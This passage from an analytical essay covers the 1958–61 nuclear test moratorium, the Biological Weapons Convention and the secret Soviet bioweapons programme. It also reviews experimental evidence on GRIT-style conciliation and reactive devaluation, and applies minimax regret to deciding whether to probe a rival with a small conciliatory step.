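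If the analysts were right, Khrushchev did not begin the moratorium in 1958 as cover for a surprise resumption in 1961. He kept the option to resume testing and used it when his generals and the Berlin crisis both pushed him to, which a frightened government might also have done. The Americans were hedging too. On 8 August, three weeks before the Soviet announcement, the White House asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan to resume testing, according to the State Department's *August 1961*. But Soviet preparations were much further along.

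Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. Atmospheric tests took far longer. He ordered preparations on 2 November and gave final approval on 2 March 1962, and the series began on 25 April, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion. The series also needed a British site, Christmas Island in the Pacific. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds that London was very reluctant to resume testing and that neither its military nor its atomic scientists were pressing hard for it.

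In his address announcing the American test series, published as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy said the Soviets had carried out more than 40 tests in two months, over half of them to develop new weapons. Fourteen were of one megaton or more, which raised the Soviet total in that class from 16 to 30. The United States had run 20 such tests before the moratorium. The halt had therefore preserved a small American lead, which the Soviets overturned in one autumn.

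Yet Kennedy also said that these tests did not by themselves give the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. They gave Soviet laboratories data to work on for two or three years, and he saw a danger if the United States failed to match a second series. The breakout harmed the United States, but the country had time to recover.

### What Kennedy would have done differently

Kennedy left little doubt that he would have refused the moratorium had he known how it would end. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He had considered accepting another halt while keeping a test series ready, but rejected the idea as "impossible of execution". He said that good scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place, and that a large laboratory could not stay on alert waiting for another country to break its word. Yet the readiness for atmospheric tests that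 he promised the Joint Chiefs in 1963 lasted for three decades, so staying ready was evidently possible, at some expense.

Advance warning would have been most useful in the spring of 1961. If Washington had seen the work at the Soviet test sites then, it could have begun its own preparations and perhaps been ready to test by the autumn, without being the first to break the moratorium.

Kennedy's rule was narrower in practice than it sounded. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada during talks with Moscow. Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, added that the United States was keeping the ability to resume "at any time" and would not accept another indefinite moratorium. An open-ended halt was risky because he could not see cheating underground and might be slow to answer it. His June promise about atmospheric tests also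 fitted the rule, since American sensors could detect a large explosion in the air within hours.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return and does not seem to have told Moscow beforehand.

Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Bidgood and Revill write that the President's Science Advisory Committee had found them slow to act, unpredictable in the field and short-lived in storage. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". The United States had an enormous nuclear arsenal, and Nixon kept the chemical weapons, which his advisers considered more useful. He also faced protests over American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and 5,000 scientists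 had signed a petition demanding a review of policy.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme just as 25 years of work had succeeded. That timing makes the sacrifice look larger, but the success also risked showing other countries that a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons worked. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons and little to gain from such a demonstration. The CIA had warned in 1964 that any reasonably modern state, and many poorer ones, could acquire some chemical or biological weapons.

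Nixon also had reassuring intelligence about the Soviet Union. In 1969 the CIA believed that Soviet officers were sceptical about biological weapons and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) calls this assessment "far off the mark", comparing it with war plans that a senior Soviet scientist later described. But the assessment may have been fairly accurate when the CIA wrote it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the Soviet programme of the late 1960s as small and unproductive. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had suppressed genetics for a generation, and most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet policy changed within about two years of the CIA's assessment.

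### From the renunciation to the treaty

Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone. Moscow at first insisted on a single treaty that would also cover chemical weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats in Geneva noticed signs that it might give way, and in March 1971 it submitted its own draft. The two superpowers presented identical texts in August 1971. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

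Nixon's announcement helped start this process, so it was a success by the ordinary standard for a unilateral initiative. But the treaty was weaker than the one Britain had wanted. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the final text dropped a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspections. The American and Soviet governments cared more about their talks on nuclear missiles, and Nixon was privately dismissive of the treaty.

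The Soviet Central Committee approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, after the Soviet Union had agreed the text of the Biological Weapons Convention but before it signed. A 1973 decree set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. Smithson puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 facilities with about 65,000 staff. Its scientists engineered plague and anthrax to resist antibiotics. By 1990, according to Leitenberg, they had tested 13 agents for use as weapons, and seven or eight reserve factories could together start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

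The West had one strong clue, an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk that killed dozens of people downwind in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but by March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four informants, including a physician who had talked to doctors treating the victims. Solid confirmation came only in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain.

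American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow about the programme up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg says that Politburo documents prove he knew about it, although Soviet officers also habitually lied to him. Smithson reports that he approved a five-year plan for new agents in 1987, the year his nuclear test halt ended. Inferring from that halt that Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race would have been largely correct for nuclear weapons but wrong for biological weapons such as anthrax.

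### Disbelief or an opening?

Some Soviet officials may have expanded the programme because they thought Nixon was lying. Sergei Rogov, a prominent Russian specialist on the United States, told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them. The United States destroyed its stocks with the press watching, and in August 1972 it showed the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, around former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas adds that the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the programme that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, so they had to do the same.

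American agencies had been spreading that story themselves. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent claim that work on biological weapons was continuing in secret. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and says that the CIA and the National Security Council learned of it only in early 1971. The messages stopped by mid-1971.

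Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identifies one channel as Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who worked for the Americans, and connects the false reports with a Soviet decision to intensify the work in January 1973. If Leitenberg is right, the messages had stopped about eighteen months earlier, which weakens that connection, though they could still have influenced the larger decision at the end of 1971.

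The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what Moscow already believed. Leitenberg later told Congress that he did not think it affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former officials and scientists, and he noted that there was no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he had seen. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are poor evidence of what anyone thought in 1971. He also made the stronger point that Soviet intelligence never worked out where a secret American programme could be.

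Zilinskas looks for the explanation inside the Soviet system. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to rebuild Soviet biology after Lysenko, and he reportedly said that the Central Committee would ignore ten new medicines but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme, wanted to save it from officers who thought it useless. Genetic engineering could yield germs that an enemy would be unable to treat, and secrecy would keep the enemy from preparing for them. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was then seeking better relations with Washington. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" as they built up their strength.

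The two explanations overlap, because the claim that the Americans had a secret programme was a good argument for a Soviet one. Sceptical generals could cite Nixon's decision as proof that biological weapons had no military use. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had merely moved the work into universities and private companies. False reports from an apparently reliable spy would have helped him, even if the heads of Soviet intelligence had good reason to doubt the reports. The American deception may therefore have weakened the influence of the people in Moscow most likely to follow Nixon's example.

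Soviet records of the decision are still secret, so nobody can be sure why Moscow made it. The opportunity to gain an advantage seems to explain more than disbelief that the United States had ended its programme. Moscow had been developing biological weapons since 1928, long before it had an American programme to fear, and continued for more than twenty years after 1971 without finding one.

### What the United States lost

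Nixon would probably have renounced biological weapons even if he had known what Moscow would do. His reasons did not depend on Soviet restraint. Keeping the weapons would not have protected anyone from a Soviet biological attack, and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation.

A president who knew about the Soviet plans would have had good reason to insist on inspections under the treaty, or at least to spend more on vaccines and detection. Zilinskas judges that every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for a Soviet biological attack. Smithson and Leitenberg disagree about how much danger Americans were in. Smithson, relying largely on the defector Ken Alibek, describes plans to put smallpox and plague on long-range missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence of a warhead designed to carry them. He thinks Soviet delivery systems could not have reached any part of the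 United States except Alaska, so the likely targets would have been Western Europe and China.

| | Test moratorium | Biological weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the forbidden activity | High for large explosions in the air, low for small ones underground and for preparations | Very low: weapons work looks like medical research or drug production |
| Time before the West had solid evidence | None, because Moscow announced the tests | Almost 18 years after the expansion began |
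| Speed of the Soviet breakout | About a month from the decision to the first test | Up to a year to start mass production |
| American reserve | Laboratories, but no atmospheric series ready | Nuclear and chemical weapons |
| American response in kind | Two weeks underground, nearly eight months in the air | None, and none needed for deterrence |

The United States was much better at detecting a Soviet nuclear test than a Soviet biological weapons factory, yet the Soviet test series caught it without something it wanted. It stayed ignorant of the biological weapons work for far longer, but its nuclear weapons limited the harm. A hidden breakout in a field where it had nothing similar to fall back on would have put it in serious trouble.

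### Signatures and conduct

A signature on a treaty without inspections is almost no evidence of a government's intentions, because a government that plans to ignore the treaty gives up nothing by signing. Suppose that in 1972 Washington had thought Moscow was equally likely to be security-seeking or exploitative, and had given it a 90 percent chance of signing in either case. After the Soviets signed, Washington should still have put the chance that Moscow was security-seeking at 50 percent.

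If the text had kept the British inspections, an exploitative Moscow might have had a 10 percent chance of signing. A security-seeking Moscow also disliked foreign visitors, so its chance might have been only 50 percent. A signature would have raised Washington's confidence that Moscow sought security to 83 percent, and a refusal would have lowered it to 36 percent. By dropping inspections, the two governments made agreement easier but gave up most of what Washington could have learned from it.

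The test moratorium provided better evidence while it lasted. Every month without an explosion delayed Soviet weapons designers, whatever Khrushchev intended, and American sensors could confirm much of the halt. But those sensors could not detect a crew digging a shaft or laying cables, so a month without tests was weak evidence that the next month would have none. Even when both sides can observe a halt, each needs some monitoring of the other's preparations, or enough readiness that the other would not gain from a surprise.

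Moscow had the same difficulty with American conduct. Petrovsky could see that the laboratories he visited were changing hands, but not what was happening at every university and drug company in the country. Likewise, an inspector who found one data centre idle would not know what another was running. A government learns less from watching a site close if the work could easily continue elsewhere.

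The United States and Britain eventually asked for evidence that was harder to fake. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and that September Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military biological facilities. Russian negotiators dragged out talks on how to arrange the visits until the talks collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

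## What do experiments show about how people answer and read conciliatory steps?

Historical cases rarely isolate the effect of a conciliatory step because so much else changes at the same time, as it did between Gorbachev's nuclear test halts of 1985 and 1991. In a laboratory, researchers can change the step and hold everything else constant. Psychologists have studied Osgood's idea this way since the 1960s, usually by having students play a game against a fixed script that they believed was another person. Because the script made the conciliatory moves, these experiments measured how people answer such moves. Separate research examines how people interpret the answers they get.

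### Missiles into factories

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an early test in *Inducing Trust* (1968). Their subjects played an arms-race game in which each side repeatedly chose how many missiles to convert into factories. Both sides prospered if both converted, but a side that kept its missiles while the other converted gained at the other's expense. Subjects played against scripted moves. One script copied the subject's last move, and another disarmed slightly further than the subject had. Some subjects also received truthful advance notice of the script's moves. Subjects cooperated most when the conciliatory script came with honest notice, though only modestly more than they did with plain copying.

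Ten years later the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the experiments relevant to Osgood's proposal and judged them broadly favourable to it. He also ran his own experiments, in which subjects played 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a script. The script typically cooperated half the time for the first ten rounds, which gave subjects little reason to trust it. It followed the strategy under test for the next ten rounds, then cooperated every time without comment for the last ten.

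One of these experiments comes close to the situation of a government taking an initiative. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, Lindskold (1979) had 96 people choose before, after or at the same time as the script. Those who chose after it could exploit a cooperative move without risk, much as country B could wait for A's battalion to leave before deciding what to do. GRIT still drew more cooperation from them than a script that kept cooperating half the time, and it also did so in the other two positions.

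### Talk, consistency and retaliation

Lindskold and Collins found that GRIT also beat tit-for-tat, a harder comparison than a script that cooperates half the time, with both individuals and groups. But their GRIT script included messages explaining it, while their tit-for-tat script had no messages, so the messages might have made the difference.

Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, tested the effects of strategy and communication separately. Eighty subjects played a game with six levels of armament against either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication explaining the strategy. GRIT with communication drew more cooperation than GRIT without it or either version of tit-for-tat.

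Talk has to be honest, however. One of Lindskold and Collins's scripts used announcements to deceive, and it drew less cooperation than GRIT. Research on bargaining also suggests that communication matters. Earlier reviews of bargaining experiments had concluded that a hard line earns an individual the most, but in many of those experiments the bargainers could not talk to each other. *To Match or Not to Match?* reports that negotiators tended to reciprocate a cooperative offer rather than exploit it when the other side had made its cooperative intent clear.

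The evidence on consistent but unexplained cooperation is mixed. *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) compared GRIT with tit-for-tat and with a script that always cooperated without explaining why. Over ten rounds, only GRIT made subjects more cooperative. In the 1978 experiment, though, GRIT's lead disappeared towards the end, after every script had switched to steady, unannounced cooperation, while in the 1979 experiment the lead lasted through the same kind of final block. Unexplained cooperation may eventually work as well as GRIT, but a government that relies on it has to wait longer and cannot count on the result.

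Retaliation is harder to assess, because Lindskold built it into GRIT and did not test GRIT without it. Other experiments from the 1960s found that players usually exploit a partner who cooperates no matter what they do. Santa Barbara (1972) instead studied how real pairs of players behaved before they settled into cooperation or conflict. Pairs that became highly cooperative had used what the thesis calls cautious trust, which combines cooperative signals with firmness.

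Even when GRIT included some firmness, Betz's subjects took advantage of the GRIT player more often than of the tit-for-tat player, although explicit communication made them less likely to deceive the GRIT player. Betz suggested modifying the strategy to prevent this exploitation. The obvious modification, adding tit-for-tat to GRIT, had no advantage over ordinary GRIT in a later six-choice game with 120 subjects.

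### When everyone answers

Lindskold and his colleagues classified their 87 subjects as cooperators or competitors beforehand, and both groups responded cooperatively to GRIT. This is the most encouraging result in Lindskold's series for a peacemaker, but it is a problem for a government testing a rival. If competitors reciprocate about as often as cooperators do, *q* and *m* are nearly equal, and the government can learn very little from a reply about which kind of rival sent it.

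Cooperators did cooperate somewhat more than competitors in the last ten rounds, when the script cooperated every time and no longer punished exploitation. This makes sense, because even competitors have a selfish reason to cooperate when they expect punishment. Retaliation probably helps GRIT produce cooperation but makes it harder to tell who would have cooperated without it.

A different experiment, which grew out of a survey by the psychologist Scott Plous, found a much more useful contrast. Plous doubted that the nuclear arms race was a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous 1985) used answers from the United States Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, together with declarations by both governments. Plous concluded that the two sides were in a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side most wants mutual disarmament but wrongly believes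 that the other would rather arm alone. In the terms used earlier, both are security-seeking and each takes the other for exploitative.

Plous (1987) had subjects play either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a perceptual dilemma. Some faced a scripted opponent that matched their moves, while others faced one that cooperated unconditionally for a while before it began matching. When the opponent only matched, subjects in both games stayed competitive in their choices, feelings and attitudes. When it first cooperated unconditionally, subjects in the perceptual dilemma then cooperated significantly more than those in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

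This is the closest laboratory experiments have come to a successful probe. Frightened and greedy subjects behaved alike when the other player only matched their choices, but a conciliatory opening made them behave differently. As with the two types of rival, reassurance can change the choice of a player who arms out of fear, but it gives a player who prefers exploitation no reason to stop, at least until the matching starts.

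Plous and Lindskold varied different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Lindskold's cooperators and competitors differed in temperament but played for the same payoffs, while Plous changed the payoffs, which are closer to a rival's aims. Lindskold's script also included retaliation during the test, whereas the opening moves in Plous's version came with no punishment. A first mover that wants to learn about its rival may therefore have to leave some exploitation unpunished for a time, which it can risk only if each step is small.

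Plous set in advance when his script would begin matching. A real government has to decide when to begin, and it may have other ways to sound out the rival first. In a game described in Pilisuk's *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (1984), a player could ask to inspect the other's weapons before making a move, and the other could refuse. Some versions also allowed a surprise attack that ended the game. Pilisuk studied how players used inspection to communicate their intentions. Each side has to interpret the other's request or refusal, as Washington did when Khrushchev refused inspectors in 1963.

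### Raising the stakes

Osgood wanted steps to grow, but most of the GRIT experiments used rounds of equal value. Economists have studied growing stakes separately. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) set the stakes themselves in their experiment on starting small, but rivals have no third party to set stakes for them.

Andreoni and colleagues let players choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They played 20 of these games in about 90 minutes, each with a new, randomly chosen partner, and were paid their earnings in cash. The players learned to start small, putting less at stake in the first round than in the second. This helped their earnings more when they chose it than when the researchers imposed the same division.

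One possible reason is that a proposal to start small may suggest an interest in later rounds, since a player who wants to cheat immediately would rather have most of the money in the first round. It could also suggest a plan to cheat later, so behavior in the final round of a two-round game is weak evidence of a player's character. GRIT falls between the two conditions because the first mover chooses the size of its own step and the rival chooses how much to give up in return, but they never agree on a schedule.

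How quickly the stakes rise also matters. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, used a group game in which everyone gains if all members contribute and contributors lose if anyone holds back. Some groups faced high stakes throughout, some jumped from low to high stakes after a few rounds, and some reached high stakes gradually. The gradual groups coordinated best once the stakes were high.

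That supports Osgood's use of small steps with frightened rivals. It doesn't show that they work with exploitative ones, because no member of these groups could gain by holding back when all the others contributed. The game resembles the Stag Hunt, in which the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what others will do. If the first mover also doubts the rival's aims, a gradual increase builds its confidence just as well when it ought to be worried.

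### From students to governments

The GRIT experiments are small. Betz tested 80 subjects, 20 in each of four conditions, and Lindskold tested 96, with 16 for each combination of strategy and position. Much of the evidence also comes from Lindskold and his colleagues, who used similar scripts and games. The pattern is consistent enough to take seriously, but estimates from such small samples would be imprecise even if governments behaved the same way as undergraduates.

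Laboratory subjects have no generals, allies or voters to consider, and they cannot secretly arm themselves. At worst, they receive a smaller payment. Jervis's point about fear of exploitation suggests that these differences matter a great deal. A security-seeking player may take a chance on a stranger for a few dollars but refuse a similar chance when losing could mean losing a war. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate how readily a security-seeking government will reciprocate.

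Lindskold and Collins found GRIT equally effective with groups and individuals, although other research had found groups less conciliatory in how they tried to influence others. This eases a minor concern about using GRIT with governments, which decide collectively. Unlike governments, however, the groups in the experiment had no factions with budgets to defend.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online survey experiments, begun in 2019, that used an imaginary war with Iran. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had designed the scenario to resemble President Truman's choice in 1945. The study found no general human approach to using nuclear weapons. People's preferences depended heavily on the context, on how they thought about the problem and on personal quirks. The experiments did not test conciliation, but if individual leaders vary as much over concessions, the average response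 of 80 subjects is a weak guide to what one president or general secretary will do.

The behaviour of real governments is a better check. Wheeler and Leng (1979), in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, classified each side's strategy in 20 serious twentieth-century disputes between pairs of states as bullying, reciprocating, appeasing or trial-and-error. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid both war and a diplomatic defeat. The sample is small, and states may choose to reciprocate when a dispute is already easier to settle.

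In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied everyday relations as well as crises among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about four decades. They used event data, which are lists of public acts between governments, taken from news reports and scored from hostile to friendly. Each power acts towards two others, so there are six streams of behaviour. Goldstein and Freeman estimated each stream from the recent past of all six, using a statistical method called vector autoregression. If Washington became friendlier to Moscow, and Moscow then became friendlier to Washington than its own past conduct would predict, that counts as reciprocity.

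They found that the powers did reciprocate, but also that how a government had recently treated a rival strongly predicted how it would treat that rival next. This inertia helps explain why a single friendly step so often seems to have no effect, and it gives some support to Osgood's rule of persistence. It also made sense to include all three powers, since a government may be responding to a third party, as Khrushchev partly was to China in 1963.

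Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, compared laboratory experiments with studies of states. Both showed that general reciprocity usually works, provided that one side is willing to take unilateral steps when the two are stuck in mutual hostility. This agreement makes the laboratory finding more likely to be real, because the two kinds of evidence have such different weaknesses.

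But both kinds of evidence mainly bear on Osgood's purpose. Event data can help a government estimate how often a rival will reciprocate, but they cannot distinguish a sincere rival from one that is biding its time, because both leave the same public record. In such data, the Soviet Union's signing of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 counts as a friendly act, but the secret expansion of its biological weapons programme does not appear.

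### Reading the answer

A probe also depends on who interprets the rival's response. Yoder and Haynes found strong support for Kydd's model, but their players had no history with one another, whereas a foreign ministry has to interpret the moves of a rival it has distrusted for decades.

After the game, Lindskold's competitors rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. They also rated themselves as more competitive. A government that would itself exploit a concession may assume that its rival would too, and so read every friendly reply as mimicry, even a sincere one.

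People also think less of an offer because an adversary made it, a tendency that psychologists call reactive devaluation. *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (Ross and Stillinger, 1991) describes a survey of Americans about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. When told the plan was Reagan's, 90 percent of respondents thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 percent when the plan was attributed to unnamed analysts and 44 percent when it was attributed to Gorbachev.

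Some of that drop is reasonable, because a passer-by who cannot judge the details of an arms proposal may fairly suspect that a Soviet leader would offer only what suited Moscow. The same reaction is harder to defend in people who know the subject well. Ifat Maoz and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli proposal lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

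Even concessions that require a real sacrifice may fail to persuade the people who most need persuading. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals most changed the minds of respondents who had needed the least reassurance, which widened the gap between them and those who had needed more.

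Under Bayes' rule, people who agree on how strongly a reply counts as evidence should usually end up closer together. Suppose one of A's ministers is 80 percent confident that B is security-seeking and another is only 20 percent confident. If both think a security-seeking B is seven times as likely to have sent the reply as a B that is not, their confidence rises to 97 and 64 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 33. If the sceptic instead thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely, her confidence rises to just 23 percent, and the gap grows to 74 points.

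The sceptic may have good reasons, rather than a bias, for thinking that an exploitative B would have sent the same reply, as some of Reagan's officials believed about Gorbachev's test halt. But if she treats friendly behaviour as weak evidence and every hostile act as strong evidence, nothing B does could improve her opinion much, and the probe would waste A's time.

Devaluation can also make a cooperative rival look unresponsive. A security-seeking B would answer the most informative of A's earlier initiatives seven times in ten, and an exploitative B only one time in ten. If A's analysts dismissed half of all friendly replies as propaganda, roughly the effect that Gorbachev's name had in the survey, they would record no reciprocation from a security-seeking B 65 percent of the time instead of 30. An apparent refusal would lower A's confidence that B is security-seeking from 40 to 18 percent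 if the analysts forgot about their own bias, but only to 31 percent if they allowed for it.

The analysts will know that a reply came from B. To avoid dismissing it for that reason, they can write down, before A announces its step, which replies would count as cooperative and how likely each type of rival would be to make them. It is harder to call a reply worthless after estimating its likelihood in advance. They can also ask how they would have read the same reply from a neutral country. The list of replies can stay private, so A can still follow Osgood's advice and publicly invite B to respond in any form it likes.

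## When is a conciliatory step low-regret?

Whether A should take a conciliatory step depends on both how each type of rival would respond and which type B is likely to be. A's analysts may agree about the responses, but its ministers disagree about B's type. One is 80 percent confident that B is security-seeking, and another is only 20 percent confident. If they averaged their estimates, A would be acting on a probability of 50 percent, which neither minister believes.

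In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage set out minimax regret, a rule for choosing between options without knowing the probability of each outcome. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded, given how things turned out. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, presents it as a reasonable rule for a government that cannot credibly put odds on the possibilities it faces. It does not guarantee the best choice, since nobody knows which choice that is.

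An older rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under maximin, A would always race, because B can exploit restraint but cannot exploit racing. A would also refuse every probe, however informative, because even a small one leaves A slightly worse off if B is exploitative. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic". *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) recounts his complaint that it can lead to the absurd conclusion that no experiment should ever change what anyone does.

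### The regret of a probe

Suppose A's payoff is 10 from mutual restraint with a security-seeking B, −10 from restraint that B exploits, and 0 from racing, whatever B wants. A can race, restrain itself fully at once, or probe first. Probing reduces A's payoff by 1. A then restrains itself fully if B answers the probe and races if B does not. As before, *q* is the chance that a security-seeking rival answers and *m* the chance that an exploitative one does.

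If B is security-seeking, A's best choice is immediate restraint, with a payoff of 10. The probe yields 10*q* − 1 on average, so its expected regret is 11 − 10*q*. If B is exploitative, A's best choice is to race, with a payoff of 0. The probe then yields −10*m* − 1 on average, so its expected regret is 1 + 10*m*. The table uses *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.1.

| A's choice | Payoff if B is security-seeking | Regret | Payoff if B is exploitative | Regret | Largest regret |
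|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Restrain fully at once | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Probe first | 6 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

Under minimax regret, A should probe. Manski points out that the expected regret of a decision rule is the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss. If B is security-seeking, it still stays silent three times in ten, and A then races and forgoes a gain of 10. A's expected regret is therefore 0.3 × 10 = 3, plus 1 for the probe itself, for a total of 4.

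Neither minister would choose the probe based on their own odds. The hopeful one expects 6 from immediate restraint and 4.4 from the probe, while the sceptic expects 0 from racing and −0.4 from the probe. But choosing the probe would lower their expected payoffs by only 1.6 and 0.4 respectively, whereas adopting the other minister's preferred policy would lower either's by 6. A minister whose confidence in B was between 25 and 67 percent would prefer the probe to both alternatives.

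### Etzioni's "maximum gain, minimum regret"

Amitai Etzioni, who named the Kennedy experiment, called his own version of Osgood's strategy gradualism. According to Nikolas Gvosdev's study of his ideas, *Communitarian foreign policy*, Etzioni described it as a "maximum gain, minimum regret" strategy. He may not have meant "regret" in Savage's technical sense, but the example gives a way to check his claim.

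With the probe, A gets 6 from a security-seeking B instead of the maximum of 10, but the probe has much less regret than either extreme. This fits Etzioni's description of the gradualist way as neither an arms race nor a surrender, which The Harvard Crimson's *'Gradualist' Stresses Synchronized Peace* reported from his February 1962 talk to a Harvard audience.

A could do better than either extreme without a probe, by holding back in half of its programmes and racing in the other half. If the payoffs shrink in proportion, A gets 5 or −5, and its regret is 5 either way. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a general formula for the lowest maximum regret that such a mixture can reach, which is the product of the two all-or-nothing regrets divided by their sum, here 100/20. The probe does better than 5 only if *q* is above 0.6 and *m* is below 0.4. If half of all exploitative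 rivals would answer the probe, the probe's largest regret is 6, and A would do better to skip it and hedge by splitting its programmes.

A can also combine the probe with hedging. If it maintains one-sixth of full restraint even when the rival doesn't respond, its largest regret falls from 4 to 3.5, because some rivals that don't respond are security-seeking. This modestly supports Osgood's advice to persist without enlarging the steps.

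Etzioni's claim fails badly if every exploitative rival mimics (*m* = 1), because the probe's largest regret is then 11, which is worse than racing. Yet the steps he preferred are easy to mimic. Heinrich, in *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism*, notes that Osgood wanted some real reduction in the threat to the other side, whereas Etzioni wanted steps whose weight was mainly "psychological". A gives up almost nothing by taking a symbolic step, but B can answer with another symbolic step, and an exploitative B also gives up little by doing so. A will hardly regret the exchange itself, but it may greatly regret treating B's reply as a reason for full restraint.

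### Smaller steps after the reply

A can fix this by answering B's reply with another small step. Suppose A divides full restraint into five steps, and on each one gains 2 if B matches it and loses 2 if B exploits it. A takes each step only after B has matched the last, and goes back to racing as soon as B exploits one. Even if every exploitative B answers the probe, A loses at most 1 on the probe and 2 on one step, so its largest regret against an exploitative rival falls from 11 to 3. Against a security-seeking B that keeps matching once it has started, A's regret is still 4.

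Instalments also give a good relationship more chances to break down. If a security-seeking B has a 5 percent chance of dropping out at each instalment, perhaps because of an election or a misread signal, A's regret against B rises to about 5. With ten smaller instalments, it would rise to almost 6.

The repair also depends on A being able to take back what it has already given. If it cannot, a patient B will match four instalments and cheat on the fifth, when A has the full 10 at risk. A's largest regret is then 11 again, leaving aside whatever A gained in the meantime. If A could recover half of the first four instalments, its largest regret would be 7.

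### What the rule cannot settle

Under minimax regret, the ministers don't have to agree on what B wants, but they still have to agree on how each type of B would behave. If the analysts can say only that *m* is between 0.1 and 0.5, a cautious A has to use 0.5, and the probe then does worse than half-restraint. The figure of 4 is also an average over B's possible responses. A will get only one response, and its regret will be 11 if a security-seeking B stays silent or an exploitative B replies and then cheats.

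Another, odder weakness of the rule is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the others it recommends, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains. Suppose a general adds a crash weapons programme to A's list, worth 9 if B is exploitative and −20 if B is security-seeking. The programme's largest regret is 30, so A rejects it. But against an exploitative B, A now measures every other option against 9 instead of 0. This raises the probe's largest regret to 11, while racing's stays at 10, so the rule recommends racing.

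In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski argues that this is not a good reason to dismiss the rule, because when the rule picks a single option, no other option does at least as well in every case and better in some. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but in a cabinet, whoever draws up the list of options has some control over the result.

A government that races may also never learn whether it missed a chance of mutual restraint, because A gets 0 from racing whichever type B is. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno) extends the rule to decision makers who may not learn the truth afterwards. The table assigns a regret of 10 to both a missed chance and a betrayal, but a politician may give the betrayal more weight, because voters will hear about it and probably never hear about the missed chance.

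### Costs outside the sum

The loss of 1 includes only what the step itself gives up. The probe's largest regret is only 1 lower than half-restraint's, so quite small additional losses could cancel its advantage, although half-restraint would also incur some of them.

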